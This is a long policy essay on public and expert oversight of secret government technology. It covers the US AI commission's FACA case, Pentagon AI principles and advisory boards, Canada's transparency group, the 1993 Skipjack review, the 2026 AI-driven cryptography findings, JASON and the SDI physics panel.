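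The government then argued that because the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, so FACA did not apply. McFadden disagreed in June 2020. He reasoned that the commission counted as an agency under FOIA's broad definition, but it could only investigate and recommend, which is what advisory committees do. Congress had also exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission from FACA in the same 2018 law, but not the AI commission. As a fallback, the government argued that the members were permanent part-time federal employees, but Congress had made them temporary.

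Few university departments could have run the case that EPIC won. FACA gives private groups no right to sue, and the judge dismissed EPIC's claims under the Administrative Procedure Act because the commission had no binding powers. EPIC won only by asking for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes officials carry out a clear legal duty.

The commission began releasing records in January 2020 and had handed over thousands of pages by July 20, when it held its first public meeting, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). A report on best practices for advisory commissions, which the commission received in early 2019, helps to explain the early secrecy. EPIC (2020) found that the report contained no recommendations about transparency or public participation.

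The two sides settled in July 2021. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that EPIC called the case "a great success" that had forced the commission to open key meetings. Opening them was a real gain in access, but it came only about eight months before the final report was due, when the members had already heard most of their evidence in private. There is no good public evidence that a comment changed the report, which the commission published in March 2021. Showing that one did would require comparing the comments with successive drafts.

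### The Pentagon's AI principles of 2019

The Defense Innovation Board, a group of civilians from technology companies, business and universities, consulted the public without a court order. In July 2018 Pentagon leaders asked the board to propose ethical principles for military AI. According to the Department of Defense, the board interviewed more than 100 people and held public listening sessions over the next 15 months, while an informal working group of officials met every month. The board had announced three listening sessions, the first at Harvard in January 2019. But Inside Defense's *DIB kicks off public debate over AI principles for the U.S. military* (2019) described a March meeting at Carnegie Mellon University as the first, so the Harvard session may not have taken place as planned.

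*Will the Pentagon adopt these five AI principles?* (2019), a news article reposted on a blog, reports that the study also included a classified exercise with a red team, a group whose job is to attack a proposal. The exercise was meant to test the principles against the military's ideas at the time for using AI on the battlefield. This is a sensible way to combine open and closed review, because reviewers could test the draft against real cases that the public could not discuss.

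On October 31, 2019, the Defense Innovation Board met at Georgetown University and voted on the principles, which called for military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) show how little the public could do at that stage. Members debated whether AI systems need an "off switch", then approved the principles unanimously. The moderator opened the floor to comments twenty minutes later, after two other items. Speakers had up to two minutes each, and the rules barred board members from replying.

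The minutes list 20 comments, only a few of them about AI ethics. One person asked how to avoid racial bias in facial recognition, and another thanked the board for its work. Others raised contracting rules, the withdrawal from Syria and a cloud-computing prototype that had run out of money. The board had already approved the text, so people had no reason to prepare detailed criticism of it. The comments therefore don't show how much the public could have contributed. The listening sessions earlier in the year were a better opportunity for useful criticism.

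The board could only make recommendations, and Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted its five principles in February 2020 with looser wording. The board had wanted people to remain responsible for the outcomes of AI systems as well as their development, deployment and use, but the Pentagon left out outcomes. The Pentagon also promised to "minimize" unintended bias, where the board had written "avoid". The board had provided for "human or automated" deactivation of a system that misbehaves, while the Pentagon asked only for the ability to switch it off. Officials made these changes after the public had finished commenting. No public record appears to link wording in either version to a particular comment.

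The principles have since lost much of their standing. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention them, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). Under the strategy, officials must put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, an approach that Anthropic resisted. One former defence official told Defense One that policy documents were "window dressing" as long as testing standards stayed high. But the Pentagon had cut the office that oversees weapons testing by about half in May 2025, which is cause for concern even on that view, although the official thought the armed services' own testing could make up for it.

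### What happened to the advisory boards after 2024

Since January 2025 the government has closed, emptied or reorganised most of the committees on AI and security that people could write to. In its first week the new administration removed all members of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the AI Safety and Security Board, as Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported. That board had included AI company chiefs, academics and civil rights leaders.

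The department abolished it on March 7, along with seven other bodies, including its committee on data privacy. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cited a presidential order to cut unnecessary committees and said that ending these eight was in the department's best interest, but gave no reason specific to any of them. The department kept its general Homeland Security Advisory Council but reduced it from 40 members to 35, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Secretary renews Homeland Security Advisory Council*.

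The Pentagon paused most of its committees in March 2025 for a 45-day review. Each had to explain in one page how its advice helped the country and fitted the president's goals and Secretary Hegseth's priorities, such as "restoring the warrior ethos". On April 23 Hegseth ended the service of all members of the committees under review, saying the department needed "fresh thinking". His deputy could keep individuals whom a committee needed for urgent national security work. The earlier review order, attached to Hegseth's memo *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (Department of Defense, 2025), also told officials to revoke the security clearances of everyone on the diversity committee, which the department was closing, without accusing any of them of wrongdoing.

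Hegseth later brought back most of the committees. A September 8 memo restored 39 in phases, according to Military Times' *In reversal, Pentagon keeps women's advisory group, adds four more* (2025). The memo also listed as "pending establishment" a new board of advisers for the Pentagon's senior AI official, which Congress had required. But the officials who sponsor each committee first had to check that its charter matched the president's priorities, and Hegseth had to approve the new members. An adviser appointed this way may hesitate to tell him that an AI programme is unsafe.

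In January 2026 Hegseth merged the Defense Innovation Board with the 70-year-old Defense Science Board, which produced technical studies and met in private. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presented the merger as a way to get faster answers. The announcement did not mention whether the merged board would meet in public, and a spokesperson did not answer Defense One's request for comment. The closed Huntsville meeting suggests that the new board, like the Defense Science Board, will meet in private at least some of the time.

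Public participation had already been uneven. The Defense Innovation Board received 77 written comments before its January 2024 meeting (Defense Innovation Board, 2024). It received none for its January 2025 meeting, in the last week of the Biden administration, "due to time restrictions" (Defense Innovation Board, 2025). According to the transcript, the meeting notice appeared the day the board met. FACA's regulations normally require at least 15 days' notice but allow less in exceptional circumstances.

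### Canada's transparency group

Canada's government set up the National Security Transparency Advisory Group in 2019 to advise the security agencies and the Deputy Minister of Public Safety, the department's top civil servant. It is a standing group of outsiders who question the agencies without seeing their secrets. Its members have included a criminologist, a privacy lawyer, community advocates and a former national security adviser to the prime minister.

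Public Safety Canada's *National Security Transparency Advisory Group (NS-TAG)* sets out terms that make the group fairly dependent on the department. The deputy minister appoints up to 11 unpaid members for two years, may reappoint them for one more, and can dismiss those who break the rules. One member may be a senior official, who then serves as co-chair. Members need only Reliability Status, a basic background check that does not give access to classified files. They may use what they hear in meetings but not reveal who said it, and they must keep their advice confidential until the whole group agrees on it. However, the members choose their own topics, and the government publishes their reports.

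The National Security Transparency Advisory Group's fourth report, *The Digitization of National Security*, came out in July 2024 and discussed AI at length. The group found that the extent of AI use in national security was unknown, and that agencies often did not fully know which tools their own staff used. The group had met with the border agency, the domestic intelligence service and the signals intelligence agency, and had difficulty learning what data they collected and how long they kept it. Earlier, it took an investigation by the privacy commissioner to reveal that the national police were using facial recognition software from Clearview AI.

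The group recommended that every security agency publish detailed plans describing how it uses AI, how it intends to use it, and its safeguards against bias and other harms. It wanted the police to explain the programme they had set up after the Clearview affair to approve new technologies. It also called for independent review of how agencies design and use algorithms, and asked the government to consider extending a proposed AI law to its own institutions. That bill lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended.

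The intelligence agencies agreed that transparency mattered but said their security mandates limited what they could disclose, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Spy watchdog reviewing Canadian security agencies' use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The uncleared group could not test that claim, but the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can, because it has a legal right to see almost everything the agencies hold, including classified files but not cabinet confidences. By January 2026 it had begun a study of how the agencies define, use and oversee AI, which may include inspecting some systems directly.

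The review covers much of what the group had asked about, but the reviewers may have chosen the subject on their own. The review's chair, as reported, does not credit the group in the letter. The group has been less active. Public Safety Canada's *The National Security Transparency Advisory Group (NS-TAG)* lists only one meeting after May 2023, in December 2024.

### Can people comment usefully on what they cannot see?

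The Canadian group's trouble in getting answers supports the main objection to written comments, which is that people without access to secret information know too little to help. Deeks (2023) makes a related point in *Who's Tackling Classified AI?*, arguing that the principles US security agencies have published endorse values such as safety and accountability but are too general to settle hard cases. Deeks asks, for example, whether the CIA should use deepfakes to affect foreign elections, and how often a security agency should tolerate a language model making things up.

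Deeks suggests putting such questions to people who already work on secret government work. Agencies would give a wide range of officials some training in AI, present them with realistic cases, and collect their answers with software like Pol.is, which Taiwan used to find common ground on regulating Uber. Pol.is users post short statements and vote on other people's, but they cannot reply, which discourages trolling. The software maps where groups agree and disagree. Moderators would work towards agreed positions and report them to senior policymakers.

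Deeks anticipates the complaint that this leaves the executive branch overseeing itself, and answers that diplomats, spies, engineers and government lawyers see things differently from one another. They do, but they all work for the same executive branch, and few would gain from opposing a programme their superiors want. Deeks expects the government to hear from outside groups as well, so the poll would supplement public comments.

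Defenders of public comment reply that agencies can publish their goals, limits and thresholds while keeping technical details secret. This works well for some questions, such as those about deepfakes. Deeks asked about them in a public article without revealing anything secret, and nobody needs a clearance to argue that the CIA should never fake a video of a foreign candidate. The question about made-up answers is harder because an acceptable error rate depends on what the model is for, how often it fails and whether a person checks its work. Without those facts, a commenter can reasonably ask an agency to set a maximum rate and measure against it, but cannot say what the rate should be.

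With a public list of thresholds like the one De Mooy proposes for frontier models, outside experts could point out that a dangerous cyber ability was missing, but they could not check the secret tests.

The public can comment only on what officials publish, and officials have not published the framework for reviewing frontier models. Even when a limit is published, somebody with access has to check whether the agency keeps to it. The Defense Innovation Board's classified exercise could be a model for combining public comment with classified review. Cleared reviewers could test the public's proposed limits against real programmes, then publish which ones failed and, in general terms, why. The minutes of the board's 2019 vote do not record what the exercise found. The board could have told commenters in a sentence or two whether a principle had proved unworkable, without naming the weapon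 that principle would have ruled out.

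## Cryptographers asked to judge secret findings, in 1993 and 2026

A government can publish the verdict of a classified review and keep the details secret, as the Defense Innovation Board could have done with its exercise. The US government tried this in 1993, when it let five outside cryptographers examine a secret cipher called Skipjack. In November 2026, another group of cryptographers gave a public verdict on secret results from an AI company, which had shown the results to several of the group's members two weeks before publishing them. Cryptography is a good test of such reviews because open research can later show whether the reviewers were right.

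### Five reviewers and a classified cipher

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but still let the police listen in. Under a system called key escrow, two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap. The NSA had designed Skipjack, the cipher inside the chip, and classified it. Critics suspected that the agency had built in a secret weakness, or trap door, that would let it read messages without the escrowed keys. The White House promised to show the cipher to respected outside experts, who could report their findings publicly.

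The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited 11 experts, on condition that they obtain a security clearance and speak publicly about their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. They were well qualified. Tuchman, for instance, had led the IBM team behind the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the main civilian cipher of the time. But several had ties to the government or to Clipper. Sandia is a nuclear weapons laboratory, Kent already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers, and Maher was working on a telephone that AT&T planned to sell with the chip inside.

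The group met NIST and NSA representatives for a few days in late June and then prepared questions for a second meeting, according to the mailing-list post *technical review of the Slipjack [sic] algorithm* (Farber, 1993). The second meeting took place in July, and the reviewers dated their report July 28, about five weeks after they started. They saw the whole cipher, its designer explained the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described the agency's attempts to break it.

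The reviewers also ran tests. Brickell specified many of them, and Denning ran them at the NSA with help from its staff. *Appendix (in LaTex) to SKIPJACK Review, Interim Report* (1993) describes the first set, which examined the cipher's cycle structure. In these tests, a computer encrypts a message, turns the result into the next key, and repeats the process. If the cipher behaves randomly, the sequence should start to repeat after a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of the number of possible keys. A much earlier repeat would point to a hidden pattern that an attacker might exploit. Other tests checked whether the output looked random and whether small changes to the message or the key altered it unpredictably. Denning also examined the cipher's resistance to differential cryptanalysis, an attack that tracks how pairs of slightly different messages pass through a cipher.

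The interim report concluded that there was no significant risk of anyone breaking Skipjack by a shortcut. That left trying every key. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long and those of DES were 56, so an attacker would have 2^24 (about 17 million) times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years (24 halvings) for the cost of breaking Skipjack to fall to that of breaking DES in 1993.

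The reviewers also found that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping its design secret. They still thought the design had to stay classified, because anyone who knew it could build a compatible device that left out the police access.

Readers could check the arithmetic about key lengths but had to trust the reviewers on the rest. The reviewers in turn had to trust the NSA to some extent, because five people could not repeat in five weeks an evaluation that had taken the agency's specialists much longer. The panel could make a deliberate trap door seem less likely but could not rule one out.

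### What open research found

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a weakness in the key-escrow design around the cipher. He worked from public information and a prototype encryption card that the NSA had supplied, and had not seen the classified design.

Before each encrypted message, a Clipper device sent a 128-bit block called the law enforcement access field. The block contained the key for that conversation, encrypted with the chip's escrowed key, along with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip tested the checksum and did not decrypt the message if the checksum was wrong. The test was meant to stop people from sending a fake block that the police could not use.

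A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 passes by chance. Blaze showed that people could try random blocks on their own card until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The recipient's device would then accept the message, but investigators who intercepted it would not find a usable key. Each extra bit doubles the average time, so a 32-bit checksum would have raised it to about five years on the same card.

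The attack was too slow for most live telephone calls but practical for e-mail and stored files. It defeated the police access that the chip was designed to provide, though it did not expose anyone's messages. The NSA replied that people who wanted to avoid a wiretap had simpler options, such as encrypting the message with another product first. That was true, but it also counted against the scheme, because it meant that people could evade police access even without the attack.

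The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, which let cryptographers test the panel's main conclusion. Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir found an attack on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, or repeated scrambling steps, but it was only slightly faster than trying every key. With other colleagues, they showed that removing three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, simple steps that combine two strings of bits, made it easy to break. The safety margin was thin, though that might mean only that the NSA knew exactly how much protection it needed. Nobody published a practical attack on the full cipher in the years that followed.

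### Was the panel wrong, or was the question too narrow?

The panel's judgement of the cipher held up well. Its view that the design had to stay classified is more doubtful, since the NSA released it five years later. But by then hardly anyone used Clipper, so there was little police access left to protect.

The larger problem was that the government had asked whether Skipjack was strong, while much of the public argument was about whether officials should hold copies of people's keys at all, which a strong cipher does not settle. The reviewers saw part of this problem. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) explained that they had extended the review to other components because the security of the messages depended on the whole system. NSA staff had also briefed them on the access field in June.

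But parts of the escrow system were unfinished, so the panel put off reviewing the wider system until a final report, which never appeared. The government still adopted Clipper as a federal standard in February 1994, about four months before Blaze's finding became public. Nobody can know whether the five reviewers would have noticed the short checksum, but they would have had a better chance if the government had been required to wait for their final report.

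Blaze saw less than the panel but had more freedom to experiment. With a working card, he could run any test as often as he liked and look for ways to cheat the system. An outsider who can experiment on a device may find faults that its designers would not think to mention in a briefing.

### The National Research Council's study of 1996

Two of the Skipjack reviewers soon joined a panel on wider policy questions at the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Kent chaired the panel, and Denning served on it with Whitfield Diffie, a prominent critic of Clipper. The panel published its report, *Codes, Keys and Conflicts*, in June 1994 (Landau, Kent and colleagues, 1994).

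Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which runs studies for the national academies of science and engineering, to examine the country's whole cryptography policy. Kenneth Dam, a law professor and former deputy secretary of state, chaired the council's 16-member committee. Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, served alongside Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the NSA.

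Thirteen of the 16 members of the committee that produced the 1996 report *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* obtained clearances and received classified briefings. Those 13 concluded that the policy debate could reasonably take place without classified material. They accepted that secrets often mattered in particular operations, but thought people did not need them to understand why the policy was as it was or how it should change. The main conflict was already public. Strong encryption protects companies and citizens from spies and thieves, but it also makes wiretapping and foreign intelligence harder.

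This finding mattered because officials had often suggested that critics would change their minds if they knew what the government knew. Critics without clearances had no way to disprove this, but the 13 cleared members did so without revealing any secrets. Because the other three members had no clearances, the committee also had to make arguments that people could follow without the briefings.

The committee recommended that no law should stop Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption inside the United States. It also wanted the government to loosen export controls and not to push key escrow aggressively while the idea was untested. Officials kept promoting versions of escrow for a while but substantially relaxed the export rules in 2000. The study probably helped, although software companies and lawsuits were also putting pressure on the government.

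The committee's conclusion applies better to policy than to technical claims. Without seeing Skipjack, people could debate whether police should have access to encrypted calls, but they could not judge whether the algorithm was secure.

### The lattice results of November 2026

Most of the public-key encryption that protected the internet in the 1990s relies on problems a large quantum computer could solve. NIST has therefore standardised replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In 2026 an internal Anthropic model found a new quantum attack on some of these problems.

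Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16 and published four papers on November 30, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. Rumours spread between those dates. In late November a website appeared for the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), with a list of well-known cryptographers and the promise of a statement. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When* that people took the existence of a group meant to give calm advice as evidence of a catastrophe.

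It is unclear who convened CIRG. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, gave the first public notice of the group and then described it as "an independent review group for cryptography work, not an Anthropic group". Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Anthropic did not answer questions about the group. CIRG's website did not explain how the group chose what to review or whether it had any formal authority.

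CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, Nadia Heninger of UC San Diego, and Yael Tauman Kalai and Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT. At least five work at institutions outside the United States, in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research helped design both of the standards under threat. This is a conflict of interest, but people who know a system well enough to judge an attack on it have often worked on it. No member needed a clearance to read the drafts, so no agency could remove one by revoking a clearance.

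The group published its verdict on the same day as Anthropic's papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that Anthropic had shown the results to "several of us", so some members may not have had the full two weeks. They received a collection of mathematical results. The statement does not mention any terms of confidentiality or any access to the model, like the access evaluators inside Anthropic have to its systems.

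The attack applies to module lattices, which designers build from repeated, structured blocks to make encryption faster and keys shorter. For a fixed number of blocks, *k*, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each block. This is called quasi-polynomial time, and it grows far more slowly than exponential time. As a simplified illustration, when *n* rises from 256 to 1,024, an exponential running time of 2^*n* goes from 2^256 to 2^1,024, while *n*^(log₂ *n*) only goes from 2^64 to 2^100.

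The attack threatens the standards less than this suggests, because the real formula has larger factors in the exponent, and these grow with *k*. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep *n* fixed at 256 and add blocks when they need more security, so *n* never becomes large enough to favour the attack. CIRG estimated that even against the smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations but are still far from practical.

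CIRG therefore advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, using the highest security level each application could support. It expected researchers to improve the attack soon but did not know whether this would ever endanger real systems. Other results in Anthropic's papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower but give an attacker fewer patterns to use. The group wanted NIST to prioritise standards based on more varied mathematics, even if they were less efficient. It also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had withstood attack and how much effort they had spent. Failed attacks are useful evidence that a system is strong, but companies have little commercial reason to publish them.

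On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It told organisations to speed up their move to those standards. The agency had begun to diversify before CIRG existed by choosing a backup, HQC, that uses different mathematics. NIST agreed with the group's main conclusion, but there is no good evidence that the group persuaded it. It had received no formal advice that it was obliged to answer.

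An important advantage of the CIRG review over the Skipjack review was that any cryptographer could check the results, and the group's reading of them, once Anthropic had published the papers. The proofs were machine-checked, which left little doubt about the mathematics, but as Knodel notes, a verified proof does not establish what a result means for security. The group explained what the results meant quickly, before the rumours did more damage. This depended on Anthropic sharing the drafts early and then publishing them.

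### Discoveries that outsiders could not check

Two days after CIRG's statement, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency announced a different and potentially more serious problem. AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption.

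Officials named no affected algorithm and published no evidence. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice papers. He gave no details publicly and referred questions about the discovery's origin and secrecy to the NSA. Britain had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The British confirmation was some evidence that the discovery was real, but it gave no one outside government a way to check.

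On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). The companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the government. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

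The public now had the companies' word as well as the officials'. The two companies had found weaknesses separately, which makes it less likely that the findings are entirely mistaken. But both had consulted closely with the government about what to disclose and when, so their statement was not an independent check on the government's account.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected outsiders' attempts to fill in the missing information. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. These are the two main kinds of public-key encryption that post-quantum standards are meant to replace. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out that an ordinary computer might be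 able to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", in cryptographers' loose sense of the word. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the announcements.

None of these accounts settles the matter. Valsorda's is the easiest to examine because it starts from published guidance, but such guidance can single out an algorithm for other reasons. Academic cryptographers who might have resolved the question mostly said nothing, and Soghoian's understanding is that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

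The missing details affect practical decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, while the British agency has kept its timetable, which requires the highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030. The companies and the agency may have different systems and risks in mind, or one of them may have misjudged the danger. A hospital or bank cannot tell which is true without access to the findings, and Soghoian warns that a rushed change could itself take important systems offline.

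There was also a risk that people would apply CIRG's reassurance too widely. CIRG had judged only the lattice results and had no public role in assessing the findings about cryptography already in use. Similarly, Skipjack's favorable review did not show that Clipper was sound. The day after the US announcement, Knodel praised CIRG and concluded that "we are largely fine", without discussing the unpublished discoveries.

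### Who may do the research

Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Geo News carried the story as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). In it, two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. One of the sources said Anthropic's pause began in October, although the company still circulated its lattice papers the following month. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

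The NSA has good reason to want to see such findings first, because a practical attack on common encryption could expose bank transfers, medical records and military messages before anyone could replace the affected systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it might gain from leaving a weakness unfixed. Soghoian raises the possibility that the agency already knew of these weaknesses, which only people with access to classified files could confirm or deny.

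Secrecy may also delay others only briefly. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and one of the unnamed sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar argument, which Anthropic and OpenAI cited in their statement. She argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, but would reduce the number of people looking for weaknesses to fix.

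A clearance rule would affect outside reviewers as well as company staff. According to one of Reuters' sources, some non-American cryptographers fear the government will classify their own work and then forbid them to see it. Some of CIRG's members could face the same barrier if Anthropic wanted to show them another result. Several members could read the lattice results early because Anthropic, not the NSA, controlled access.

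Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST, not the NSA, speak for it. On the model of the Skipjack review, a small panel could examine the unpublished findings in full, then tell the public which kinds of encryption to replace first and how urgently, without explaining the attack. Officials could fairly object that naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look, but Prince and Valsorda had already pointed to elliptic curves within days, and other governments' specialists can read the NSA's guidance as closely as Valsorda did.

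## Physicists with clearances: JASON and the missile-defence studies

The government assembled the Skipjack reviewers for a single study. If it expects to need outside scientists again, it can keep a group of them cleared. The United States has done this since 1960 with JASON, an independent group of mostly academic scientists who study technical questions for defence and intelligence agencies. In the 1980s, outsiders also tried two other ways of judging President Reagan's partly secret plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. A scientific society set up its own panel, and a computer scientist resigned from the government's panel and published his reasons.

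### How JASON works

Most of JASON's members are professors. The first were mainly physicists, but the group now covers other sciences too. Members hold security clearances and do most of their work over several weeks each summer, when they are free from teaching. An agency poses a question, pays for the study and briefs the members, and a small team writes a report for that agency. The non-profit MITRE Corporation has handled the contracts and logistics.

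JASON's sponsors have included the CIA, the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists notes that civilian bodies such as the Census Bureau have also used the group. Many of the reports are classified, and sponsors can also withhold reports on less sensitive subjects. The Department of Agriculture, for example, refused a Freedom of Information Act request for a 2016 JASON report. The group does not hold the open meetings that federal law generally requires of advisory committees.

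JASON's members choose new members themselves. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that then oversaw the group, tried to take over that decision. JASON refused and, according to Physics World, faced closure until the Pentagon moved oversight to a more senior office. But sponsors can still decide what to ask JASON, and an agency that expects an unwelcome answer can choose not to commission the study.

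### A study that mattered, and one on AI

JASON's best-known success concerned nuclear testing. In 1995 the Clinton administration was negotiating a worldwide test ban, and officials disagreed about whether the treaty should allow very small explosions. Some in the Pentagon wanted to allow explosions of up to about 500 tons of TNT equivalent. The Energy Department asked JASON whether the United States needed such tests to keep its weapons reliable. The team, led by the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell, included experienced weapons designers as well as academics.

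They concluded that the country could have high confidence in its existing weapons without testing. They also concluded that very small tests would have limited value because such tests would not reach "boosting", the stage at which fusion fuel greatly increases the yield of a weapon's first explosion. The government published the conclusions in early August but kept the full report classified. On August 11 Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small.

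The heads of the weapons laboratories had also assured Clinton that they could maintain the stockpile, so JASON was not the only influence. But days before the decision, its study answered the question that divided the administration. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) cites a 2006 book that lists the push for the test-ban treaty among the group's major roles.

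In January 2017, JASON completed an unclassified report for the Defense Department, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*. It had no comparable effect that is publicly known. The members thought that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had made rapid progress, but they warned that nobody could fully explain how a network with millions or billions of learned parameters reached its answers. The usual methods for checking software therefore did not work well on such networks, which was a serious problem for weapons.

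They also advised the Pentagon to spend only modestly on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with the full range of human mental abilities, because that field was small and not advancing quickly. Their warning about checking still applies, but their advice about general intelligence was soon out of date. Five months later, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind the general-purpose language models that now dominate the field. A summer study describes a field at one moment, and AI changes so fast that a sponsor would need a new study almost every year.

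### The Pentagon drops JASON and Congress brings it back

In the spring of 2019 the Pentagon decided to end the contract JASON worked under. Officials said they no longer needed the group's advice, according to WAMC, a public radio station. Gizmodo reported that military leaders presented the decision as a way to save money. The responsible office would not discuss it. Other agencies hired JASON through the same contract, so the decision also threatened their studies. Russell Hemley, the group's chair, said those agencies still wanted advice.

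JASON's funding was due to run out on April 30. On April 25, the NNSA announced that it would fund the group for eight months from June 1. Members of Congress from both parties wrote to the Pentagon on May 3 that losing JASON could damage national security, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The NNSA's $5 million deal paid for three studies, including a classified one on how the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons age. The agency later extended the deal for up to a year, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*.

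In December 2019 Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that legislators expected the department's acquisition office to manage it instead of the research office that had let the old contract lapse. The Pentagon requested no money for the group in its next budget, and the House of Representatives added $3 million for overheads, according to a later article by the Federation of American Scientists. JASON survived because it had supporters in Congress and a second agency that needed its work, both of which a less famous group might have lacked.

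JASON was still under contract in 2026, a year after Defense Secretary Hegseth had dismissed the members of the Pentagon's formal advisory committees. On May 21 the department advertised for an organisation to manage the group, with replies due by June 3. Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026) shows that the work was limited to federally funded or university-affiliated research centres. MITRE's contract was due to expire on August 27, and the group had about 70 scholars, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. The notice is good evidence that in May the Pentagon wanted to keep JASON going, but it is unclear who has managed the group since August.

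There is also no public evidence that JASON studied AI in 2025 or 2026, though it may have done so in secret. If it did not, the government has not used a cleared group that could in principle examine the NSA's tests of frontier models without first waiting a year for clearances.

### A scientific society picks its own panel

In March 1983 Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The result was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Many early hopes for the programme rested on directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and beams of fast particles. Ideally, these would destroy a missile in its boost phase, the few minutes when its engines are burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys.

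Physicists disagreed sharply about whether this was possible. In November 1983 the American Physical Society (APS), their main professional body in the United States, authorised a study of its own. The society chose the panel, which was co-chaired by Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, a Nobel laureate for his work on lasers, and Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories. The APS hoped the government would give the panel classified information, and the Pentagon's research chief encouraged the idea. The president's science adviser offered to help find federal money, but the study took none. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation each gave $200,000, and the APS paid the rest.

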